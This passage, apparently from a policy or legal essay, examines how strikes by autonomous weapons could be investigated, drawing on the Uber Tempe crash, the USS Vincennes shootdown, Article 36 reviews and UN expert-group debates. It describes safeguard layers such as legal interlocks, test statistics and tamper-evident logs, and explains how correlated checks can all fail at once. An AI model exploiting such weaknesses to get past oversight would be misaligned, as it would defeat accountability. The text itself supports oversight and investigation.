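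The comparison works for some legal questions. Whether a truck was a military objective doesn't depend on what happened inside the planner. But a criminal court asks about a person's intent, and an engineer trying to prevent another such strike needs to know what caused this one. Suppose the planner struck the telephone truck because it was parked, and the governor then found an intelligence report that placed a radar on the same road. The justification might satisfy every encoded rule, but the aircraft would go on striking parked trucks. Benzmüller and Lomfeld hope that feeding the reasons back into training will gradually make the decisions and the reasons match. An investigator would still have to test whether they match, as with any other written explanation.

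She should also ask how often the governor fails to find a justification for a strike. If it found one for all 1,000 simulated strikes, including 200 on objects that the testers knew were civilian and had correctly described in its input, its approval of the real strike is no evidence that the strike was justified.

### AULA and its recorded verdicts

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed by Blycha and colleagues, places more emphasis on records. Every AI system would have an entry in a public register. The entry would contain no names, but the registrar would know which person or organisation was legally responsible for the system. Lawyers would pair clauses in ordinary language with versions that software can apply. A component called the legal interlock would check each act that had legal consequences before it happened. The interlock could allow the act, deny it, escalate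 it to a person, or forward it to the system that manages the clauses. A learned component could make the result stricter but could never turn a denial into permission.

AULA is mainly a scheme for commercial and government AI, but Blycha and colleagues also apply it to military engagements. The clauses would then include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. The interlock would deny any engagement outside these clauses or escalate it to a named commander. An aircraft that lost its radio link would use the clauses loaded before launch, and its authority would lapse outside the permitted area, period or classes of target. It could lose its authority altogether after an unauthorised update to its learned model.

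Each record would identify the system, the version of the clause, the verdict and the time. This could quickly settle a dispute about which rules of engagement were in force. Blycha and colleagues add that anyone with the recorded inputs could replay an "allow" or "deny" verdict. By default, though, the record contains only a digest of the data, a short code computed from them. A digest can prove that an image produced later is the one the aircraft used, but it cannot recreate an image that nobody kept. The parties can choose full recording, and a state that wanted to be able to investigate its strikes would have to do so.

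The main weakness of all these checking layers, which VAL shares, is that they can prove that the rules permit an action given certain facts, but not that the facts are true. AULA's interlock would refuse targeting data whose digest or source failed verification, but it would not have caught the error with the truck, because the classifier misread a genuine image from the right camera.

More rules don't necessarily help. Blycha and colleagues explain that if safeguards fail independently, the chance that an unlawful act gets past all of them is the product of the chances that it gets past each one. Three independent checks that each miss one wrongful strike in ten would together miss one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same label, one false label can make them all fail, and together they could miss close to one in ten.

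Escalating a decision to a person adds a different kind of safeguard, but a person who has to review many requests may start approving them by reflex. AULA would record who approved each act, though Blycha and colleagues accept that it can't control how carefully that person considered the decision.

### The Tempe crash, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB had to trace the death through the system's changing labels for Herzberg, written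 rules and human decisions, as an investigator might have to after a weapon's strike.

Uber's software labelled each object, assigned it a likely goal, and predicted its path from that goal and its earlier positions. For an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to travel along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

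| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
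| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. She was walking across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded the history of her movement. It predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. A weapon could have the same fault. If the invented aircraft had tracked the truck among civilian traffic for ten minutes and then changed its label from "other" to "radar vehicle", a rule like Uber's would have discarded those ten minutes of tracking just before the planner chose.

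The NTSB explains the software's wrong predictions better than its wrong labels. In one passage it attributes both to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed the software to consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but would not assign them the goal of crossing. The missing goal helps explain the wrong predictions, but not why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Explaining that would have required experiments on the classifier.

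### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, so the plan no longer worked and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

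After the delay, the software applied another written rule, which let it brake up to its limit of 7 metres per second squared only if that could prevent the crash. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the software would still not have braked hard for a crash it could not prevent within its limits. Even if Uber had removed both the delay and this restriction, a third rule allowed braking to build up only gradually, so reaching full strength could have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming that the brakes responded at once, gives an impact at 31 to 35 miles per hour in that case. If braking could also have built up four times as fast, as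 Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 or 23 miles per hour. An investigator who changed only one rule at a time would have underestimated the combined effect of the three.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, but it also differed in many other ways, so the rerun doesn't show how much the discarded positions mattered.

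Uber had also supplied the crash data and a playback of what the sensors recorded, and its chief of staff for self-driving cars belonged to the NTSB's group on the automation. The NTSB compared the data with recordings from Volvo's separate control modules and found them consistent. This confirmed the car's movements, but the labels still came from Uber's records. After a strike, a state would often depend on a manufacturer in the same way.

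### From the components to the people

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, which favoured its product. But in a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

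Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and other records showed that her phone had been streaming a video. The cabin camera recorded her looking down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

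The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It left the software's wrong labels out of that statement because it expected an experimental system to make errors. It wanted to know who should have guarded against them, which led it to examine Uber's managers. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have revealed operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had met jaywalkers, but the software still had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

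The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient supervision of the tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The same approach would suit an investigation of the telephone truck. If testers knew that the classifier made mistakes, an investigator should spend less time on its latest mistake and more on who had removed or neglected the safeguards.

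The legal consequences were narrower than the findings. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023. She received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

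Both sides can use the NTSB's findings. The agency found that Vasquez would have had more than an instant to react if she had been watching, but it also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. A family suing for damages could not have used the report as evidence, because US law bars NTSB reports in such cases. Their lawyer would have had to establish the sequence of labels again, using the family's own expert and Uber's data.

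## What must be tested and recorded before use

Uber could run the data from the Tempe crash through newer software only because the car had recorded what its sensors detected. Someone investigating a weapon's strike likewise depends on what the state tested and kept before the launch. If nobody tested the hypothetical aircraft's classifier on telephone trucks, and an update has overwritten the version used in the strike, even an expert may be unable to find out why the truck scored 0.91.

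### Weapon review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this weapon review itself, usually through military lawyers who question engineers and read test reports. The Protocol doesn't require the state to publish the result.

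Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. For a rifle, they can largely answer the last question by measuring its accuracy. An autonomous weapon also selects the target, so reviewers must know what it will select, which depends on where it flies. The aircraft in the earlier example, which flagged 1 per cent of civilian trucks and 90 per cent of radar vehicles, endangered civilians over busy roads but not over an empty desert.

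A sensible reviewer would approve such an aircraft with conditions. Suppose the state wants civilian trucks to make up no more than a tenth of the objects flagged, and expects two radar vehicles in the area. The area can then contain at most 20 civilian trucks, because the aircraft would flag an average of 0.2 trucks (20 × 0.01) and 1.8 radar vehicles. The law doesn't set the limit of a tenth, so someone has to choose it and be ready to defend it.

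States disagree about how far the duty to review extends. In September 2026 Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, asked the UN's expert group to delete words taken from Article 36. Ukraine's delegate said the same afternoon that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none. These and most of the other exchanges below come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts that are not official records. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants the duty to appear in a binding treaty. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the coalition objected to wording that presented the group's measures as additions to states' legal obligations.

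### When a change calls for another review

Article 36 refers to new weapons and does not mention updates. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. In September, delegates disagreed over the word "significant". The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it called more familiar to legal reviewers. The United Arab Emirates wanted "substantial", so that minor amendments would not automatically trigger a review. Russia wanted to delete the clause, arguing that the idea of a legal review already covers it.

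The United States proposed a narrower test, which would require review of any modification that could make every use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which forces may lawfully use it. The British delegate noticed another problem, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. The revised clause seemed to require a review of the modification itself, when the important question is whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully.

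Even a small change to a threshold can be significant. Suppose an engineer lowers the invented aircraft's threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, and it now flags 95 per cent of radar vehicles and 3 per cent of civilian trucks. Among 300 trucks and two radar vehicles, it will flag nine trucks and 1.9 radar vehicles on average. The civilian share of flagged vehicles rises from 62.5 to about 83 per cent. This is surely a material change in how the aircraft identifies targets. The American test would probably cover it too, because there are now fewer areas where a commander could lawfully send the aircraft.

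The answer might be different if the first review had approved a range of thresholds and set conditions for each. Choosing 0.80 within that range would then be an ordinary decision about how to use the weapon, and the commander would have to justify it under the rules on precautions.

Reviewers can at least read what is new when a rule changes. If engineers delete "seen twice" from the preconditions for a strike, the planner can strike after one look, and all of the proposed tests would seem to require the state to conduct a review. A rule that looks protective can also need a review, as the shield's fuel rule showed.

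A retrained model is harder to assess, because nobody can tell from the new parameters how its behavior has changed. Two versions of a classifier could each make ten mistakes on the same 1,000 images with none in common, so equal error rates are a poor reason to skip a review. Some testing is needed before anyone can decide whether the law requires one. Engineers can run both versions on the same encounters and pick out the disagreements. If the new version strikes in 12 encounters where the old one looked again, a lawyer should examine those 12 before deciding whether the change is material.

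Changes to the training settings are also easy to miss. An engineer might adjust the discount factor slightly without suspecting that the change had legal significance.

If a weapon keeps learning after launch, the version that strikes may be one nobody has reviewed. The December draft addressed part of this problem with a provision that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

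### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers show the classifier 300 civilian trucks and it mistakes none of them for a radar vehicle. If it has a chance *p* of mistaking each truck, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set that chance to 5 per cent:

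(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound, which means that if the true error rate were higher, more than 95 per cent of such test series would include at least one mistake.

For 300 trials, the bound on the error rate is almost exactly 1 per cent. A classifier that misidentifies one truck in 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in the test, and one that misidentifies one in 200 would have a 22 per cent chance. The manufacturer can claim to have ruled out an error rate of 5 per cent, but not one of 0.9 per cent. A single mistake in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

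With an error rate just under 1 per cent, the aircraft would flag about three civilian trucks in an area with 300. To bring the average down to one truck in every ten such flights, the error rate would have to be below one in 3,000. Testers would need 9,000 trials without an error to show a rate that low.

The arithmetic also holds only if the developers report every series of tests. Suppose they test a version, find a mistake, change the software and start again, but each new version still has an error rate of 1 per cent. After 20 versions, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one has passed 300 trials without a mistake. A report on only the successful series would be accurate but very misleading, so the state should keep the results of the failed series too.

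Trials also have to be independent. Testers might photograph ten trucks from 30 angles each and count 300 trials. If the classifier's mistakes depend on the truck and hardly at all on the angle, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent.

### Why battlefield conditions weaken the result

The bound applies only if the trucks in the test resemble the trucks in the area of the attack. Suppose 5 per cent of the trucks in that area carry telephone masts, and the classifier mistakes 80 per cent of those for radar vehicles but never mistakes any other truck. Its error rate in the area is then 4 per cent. If none of the test trucks had masts, the classifier would pass whether there were 300 trials or 30,000. If testers picked 300 trucks at random from the roads in that area, the classifier would get an average of 12 wrong, so they would almost certainly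 discover the fault.

An enemy can make the mismatch worse on purpose. Once an army learns that the aircraft responds to masts, it can fold down the masts on its radars, build decoys or park the radars beside civilian trucks. Smoke, damage and jamming can produce images unlike any in the test. Experience in combat may not correct the statistics. If a unit records each destroyed truck as a destroyed radar, a hundred flights without a reported mistake are very weak evidence that the classifier works.

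The UN delegates debated at length how closely a test should resemble a battlefield. The July 2026 draft called for testing in realistic and variable environments, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then proposed shorter wording, partly because delegations could not agree on what a realistic simulation was. He also wanted to keep the battlefield from becoming a testing ground. Australia asked him to restore "realistic", and Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom thought simulations might not always be necessary.

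Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned that without the word "variable", states could test a weapon in a narrow range of environments that did not reflect its actual use. They suggested the wording "representative and anticipated". For the telephone truck, "representative" is the more useful word, because a simulator can be visually detailed and still contain no trucks with masts.

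### What to record

Testing can't reveal every fault, so a state also needs records that let it trace the faults it missed. Different planners require different records.

| Part of the system | Keep from before the launch | Log during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Parameters, training images and labels, test results for each type of object | Original images, scores for every label, the number given to each tracked object |
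| Symbolic planner | Domain and task files, planner version, costs, the reason for each threshold | Facts held at each decision, with their source and time; the plan; the last check of preconditions |
| Learned planner | Parameters (weights), training code and data, simulator, every version of the reward, random seeds | Exact inputs, memory, value or probability of each action, random seed, action chosen |
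| Shield or checker | Rules and the model behind them | Actions proposed, how the planner ranked them, each verdict |
| People | Weapon review and its conditions, orders, settings and who chose them, warnings received | What operators saw, messages, approvals, attempts to intervene |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's sequence of seemingly random choices. If the engineers left some randomness in the program during flight, an investigator can use the seed to reproduce the choice to strike, but she also needs the same type of computer that the weapon carried.

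An aircraft that returns can store every image its classifier processes with little difficulty. Suppose each image takes 6 megabytes and the classifier processes two a second. Between the launch at 9.00 and the strike at 10.40, it would process 12,000 images, and the resulting 72 gigabytes would fit on a memory card. Ordinary video compression would save space but alter the images slightly, so in a replay the truck might score 0.89 instead of 0.91.

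A munition that destroys itself on impact has to transmit its records before then, perhaps over a jammed radio link, so its designers should decide which records it sends first. The facts, scores and action values behind one decision might take only a few kilobytes, while the images from the last ten seconds would take 120 megabytes.

The December draft would require states to have effective ways to investigate incidents, but it did not require them to keep the records an investigation needs. In September, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific institute proposed that states retain records, such as operational logs, sufficient to "recount and review" how the weapon functioned. This would greatly help an investigator of the telephone truck, although a flight log alone would not include the training images or the discarded versions of the reward.

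### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed information about it, but the captain made the decision to fire.

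Crew members told the Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship, but data tapes from the Aegis system showed that the airliner had climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it. Crew members also remembered a military identification code, but the tapes contained only a civilian one for this aircraft. Without the tapes, the investigators would have struggled to reject the testimony of several witnesses who agreed with one another.

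The recorded data did not explain why the crew had been wrong. Fogarty's team suspected that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the information unconsciously. The team thought the military code might have come from another aircraft at the airport, because an operator had left his equipment set to receive signals from there. A later theory is that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who entered the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude. To test a theory like this, an investigator needs to know what each operator entered and saw, as well as what the radar measured.

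The invented aircraft carried no crew, but the people who launched it can still be wrong about which threshold they set or whether they read a warning. They may sincerely believe their mistaken accounts, as most of the crew of the Vincennes probably did.

### Protecting the records from alteration

Evidence like the Vincennes tapes is useful only if nobody has changed it. One common protection uses digests, the short codes that can show whether a file has changed. The software adds to each log entry a digest computed from that entry and from the digest before it:

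*d*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *d*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest and H is the function that computes the code. If somebody later changes the truck's score from 0.91 to 0.99, the digest for that entry no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it.

A person who controls the whole log could change the score and recompute the later digests. To prevent this, the aircraft can send its latest digest every few seconds to an organisation outside the unit's control, such as a military inspectorate. The digest is tiny and reveals nothing useful about the mission. If the aircraft also numbers its entries and writes one every second even when nothing happens, an investigator can tell that somebody has removed the end of the log, or at least that something interrupted it.

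The state can also deposit digests of the parameters, rules and settings with the inspectorate before launch, so that an investigator can later check that the software in her laboratory is the software that flew. Digests don't protect against entries that were false when the system recorded them. If a broken clock stamped the images ten seconds late, the records would still match their digests even though the times were wrong.

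Somebody other than the unit and the manufacturer should hold a copy of the full records, because either may have a motive to get rid of them. The records may also have to last for decades, since the International Criminal Court applies no statute of limitations to war crimes. A file of parameters will be of little use by then unless somebody has also kept a computer that can run it.

### Explainability in the UN talks

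The expert group's December 2025 draft did not contain the words "explainable" or "traceable", but the July 2026 draft contained both. In the December draft, the group asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and it recommended understandable interfaces. In its August paper, the ICRC described paragraph 39(c), which included requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and urged states to keep it. Stop Killer Robots said in September that the group had "reinstated" these concepts, so earlier drafts had evidently included them.

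On 2 September the delegates discussed the paragraph, by then numbered 40(c), at length. Pakistan gave the fullest defence of keeping all four terms. Its delegate argued that a person can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and can rely on that judgement only if the weapon behaves consistently. The delegate added that without traceability and explainability, nobody can investigate effectively after an attack or hold individuals accountable. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama also supported keeping the four terms.

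Russia replied that it did not understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United States had serious concerns about the paragraph and said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. But it was willing to use some of the terms if the text tied them to existing rules on attacks.

Australia suggested that a weapon should be "adequately" predictable and explainable, by which it meant enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. The chair had removed a similar qualifier in August because delegations found it ambiguous. Singapore and Japan supported bringing it back, and Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Australia's version is better than "adequately" alone because it at least gives the explanation a purpose. But an explanation that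 is adequate for a commander before a launch may not be enough for an investigator afterwards. A commander might need to know only that the aircraft confuses masts with radars, whereas an engineer correcting the fault needs to know why.

The United Kingdom objected to "traceable" because people might misread it. Its delegate explained that the term generally refers to the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Since this meaning is so close to explainability, she suggested using only "explainability".

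The chair's next draft instead kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile, Stop Killer Robots and a speaker from Nottingham University complained about the omission on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, the chair said he had tried to clarify what the disputed terms required. He said he had also changed the opening of the paragraph so that states would ensure that people could understand the weapon, because it is difficult to ensure that they actually do.

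How much this deletion matters depends on what "traceable" means. On the British reading, a state would still have to be able to reconstruct the logic behind a decision, so much of the explainability requirement would remain. The speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability more narrowly, as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. If the invented aircraft had a learned planner, a good flight log would satisfy her definition even if nobody could explain the choice to strike. With a symbolic planner, the two definitions would differ less in practice, because an engineer could rerun the search from the same log.

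The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, separately from the July and September drafts. The chair summarised it a few days later for the committee preparing the November conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement survived, but he mentioned neither explainability nor traceability, so his summary doesn't show whether the group kept the wording of 3 September. Anyone who wants to rely on either word should quote the final report, not the drafts.

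The report is not a treaty, and Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text to create no new legal obligations. Anews reports that the November conference then gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", and that most countries supported a binding agreement while the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a General Assembly committee's October resolution, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The experts may well return to the argument about "explainable" during those two years.

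### American and NATO rules

The main American policy on these questions is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, and new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Retraining the invented planner would therefore require at least another round of testing. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that approval when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review, which the directive requires even though the United States has not joined the Protocol.

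The directive also applies the department's general AI principles. The "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for methods, data sources and documentation they can audit. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures.

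Both principles depend on the word "appropriate", and neither specifies what a state must be able to explain about a particular strike. An investigator could still use them to ask for documents. If American forces had launched the invented aircraft, she could reasonably expect somebody to have documented where the training images came from. But governments set these policies for themselves, and a victim's family could not normally enforce them in court.

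### Secrecy of source code and training data

Even complete records don't help an outside investigator if the state refuses to share them. On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye stated its understanding that nothing in the final report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. The December draft had encouraged states to exchange their practices in weapon reviews, but only voluntarily and with regard to national security and commercial restrictions.

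States have some good reasons for secrecy. Training images can reveal how an army recognises enemy radars, and an enemy who obtained the classifier's parameters could search for camouflage that would fool it. But secrecy also protects a manufacturer that trained its classifier badly. An investigator therefore needs ways to test a system without publishing everything about it.

The manufacturer could supply a sealed copy, a computer that runs the software without revealing its contents. The investigator feeds in images and receives scores and actions. She can replay the strike, remove the mast and repeat the experiment in 200 other encounters. If the state deposited a digest of the software before the launch, an independent engineer can confirm that the sealed copy matches the software that flew. If the planner is symbolic, she could learn a great deal about its rules by changing one fact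 at a time, though reading them would be much quicker.

With a sealed copy, she could not probe the network's internal activity, count the training images that show masts or retrain the classifier with new ones. A court could appoint an expert with a security clearance to do this work in a secure building and report only the conclusions. The family's lawyer would then have to trust an expert whose evidence she could not fully examine. That is a disadvantage in a trial, but it is better than having no expert.

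If the state bought the hypothetical aircraft as a finished product, the manufacturer may have kept the source code and the training data. *Responsible procurement of military AI*, a SIPRI briefing that UNODA lists among the events at the March session, described procurement as the stage at which buyers carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. It is also the best time to secure access to the code and data, because the manufacturer still wants the contract. Without a contractual right to the training data, the state may be unable to find out why its aircraft struck the truck.

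## Who is responsible, and how much explanation that requires

Suppose the state secured access to the code and data, kept every record and gave the investigator all of it. She could then replay the strike on the telephone truck and say what each component did. She would still have to decide whether anyone broke the law, which also depends on what people knew and could have done.

In the invented case, the strike killed the truck's driver. The enemy was not using the mast, the truck was parked, and nobody was firing at the aircraft, which had forty minutes of fuel left. The area contained two radar vehicles and 40 civilian trucks, two of which carried telephone masts. Before the army accepted the aircraft, testers showed the classifier 300 civilian trucks, none with a mast, and it mistook none of them for a radar vehicle. Pictures of an identical truck taken from its other side score only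 0.62, so a second look that recalculated the label would have saved the driver.

### If the planner was symbolic

The test results gave the commander fair grounds to think that the aircraft could tell trucks from radars. An aircraft that made no errors in 300 trials could still have an error rate of up to about 1 per cent. At that rate, it would flag an average of 0.4 civilian trucks in this area (40 × 0.01), compared with 1.8 radar vehicles if it detects 90 per cent of them. The attack was probably not indiscriminate. The precautions are easier to criticise, because a second look was practicable and the planner's file did not require one.

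Suppose the file's history shows that an engineer at the manufacturer entered the threshold of 0.85 four years before the flight, and that an army project officer signed the specification containing it. Neither of them planned this attack. The investigator would also struggle to show that they should have chosen a higher number, since 0.85 had produced no errors in the tests and this truck would also have passed a threshold of 0.90.

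The missing second look is harder to trace because the history records only who typed the lines that exist. The investigator has to find out whose job it was to list the conditions for a strike. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) follows the problem along a chain from the developer through acquisition and evaluation to the commander and the operator. Kwik notes that many of those who have to apply IHL's abstract principles lack legal expertise and struggle to turn the principles into concrete specifications. If the engineer was told only that the aircraft must comply with IHL, he may never have learned that lawyers would care about a second look.

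The army's officials have a weaker excuse, because they could have asked an engineer to read them the list of preconditions and learned the same afternoon that the aircraft strikes after one look. The investigator could reasonably conclude that the state failed to take a feasible precaution. Its lawyers would reply that 300 clean trials made a second look seem unnecessary, which is a serious defence. There is no good criminal case against anyone, because the commander believed the aircraft would hit a radar and the engineer did not mean to help anyone commit a crime.

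### If the planner was learned

The learned planner could have looked again, but it scored striking slightly higher. A penalty of 1.1 instead of 1 for hitting the wrong object would have reversed its choice, so the investigator needs to know who chose 1. If old training files confirm that the team lowered the penalty from 10 to stop the aircraft circling, then the team knew it was giving up second looks to save fuel. If the team told the army, the army accepted that choice. If not, the manufacturer may have to explain in a civil court why the army wasn't told.

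Whoever assembled the training images included no civilian trucks with masts. The omission affects both planners because they use the same classifier. It would be easier to excuse if such trucks were rare where the army expected to fight.

The official who accepted the test results faces more scrutiny here than in the symbolic case. The 300 trials measured whether the classifier labelled trucks correctly, but not how often the planner skipped a second look when it had time for one. Nobody could have discovered this tendency by reading the parameters, but a few hundred simulated encounters would have revealed it. Attackers have a well-known duty to verify their targets, so a careful official would probably have asked for such a test.

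The finding against the state is therefore much the same as before, and again nobody appears to have committed a crime, but the state's responsibility has to be proved differently. The investigator can point to a file that officials could have read if the planner is symbolic, but if it is learned, she has to persuade a court that they should have run a test they never ran. She will probably need an expert to say that other armies or manufacturers run such a test.

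### The same strike after a warning

In another version of this case, the commander reads in a one-page report from another unit, a week before the flight, that the classifier labelled eight out of ten trucks with telephone masts as radar vehicles. He also knows that two such trucks are working in the area. He launches the aircraft anyway, with the same settings. The software, the score of 0.91 and the strike are unchanged.

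If the reported rate is right, the aircraft will flag an average of 1.6 telephone trucks and 1.8 radar vehicles, so about 47 per cent of the objects it is ready to strike will be civilian. The commander could previously have estimated that figure at 18 per cent or less.

| Question | No warning | Warning read and ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack indiscriminate? | Probably not | Probably, on the ICRC's view, because he could expect civilian trucks to trigger a strike |
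| Did people take feasible precautions? | Arguable | No |
| Is the state responsible? | Probably, but it has a serious defence | Yes |
| Is the commander guilty if recklessness is enough? | No | Probably |
| Is he guilty under Article 30 of the Rome Statute? | No | Doubtful, because a civilian death was likely but not virtually certain |
| Is the manufacturer liable? | Depends on whether the classifier was defective | The same, unless it had the report too |

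These findings hold for both planners. To reach them, the investigator needs the report, proof that the commander read it, and his reasons for launching, but not an explanation of why the classifier reacts to masts. If he had responded to the report by requiring an operator to confirm every vehicle with a mast, and the operator had made an honest mistake, the driver would still be dead, but the commander would probably have done what the law required.

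A warning may also never reach the commander, for example because a staff officer at headquarters reads the report and files it. The state's position is almost as bad as if the commander had known, because one of its own officers did. But the commander committed no crime, so his superiors cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. The staff officer may be disciplined, but unless he wanted civilians to die, a war crimes charge against him would probably fail.

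A fictional case in Scherer's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (2016) shows how ordinary such an outcome could be. A lieutenant general, a major and a lieutenant all use a weapon that has behaved well in several conflicts. It then mistakes a house for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. Scherer argues that command responsibility requires information that puts an officer on notice of this type of violation, and that knowing machines err in general is not enough. A report about telephone masts would provide such notice. Without one, each successful mission makes it harder to blame anyone for the next mistake.

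### The responsibility gap

In the version without a warning, a man is dead and no individual has committed a crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considered three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon does something we would normally call a war crime: its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. He rejected the first two because designers and users have less control over a weapon as it becomes more autonomous, and the third because a machine cannot be punished. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's objection to simply blaming the officer, who would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

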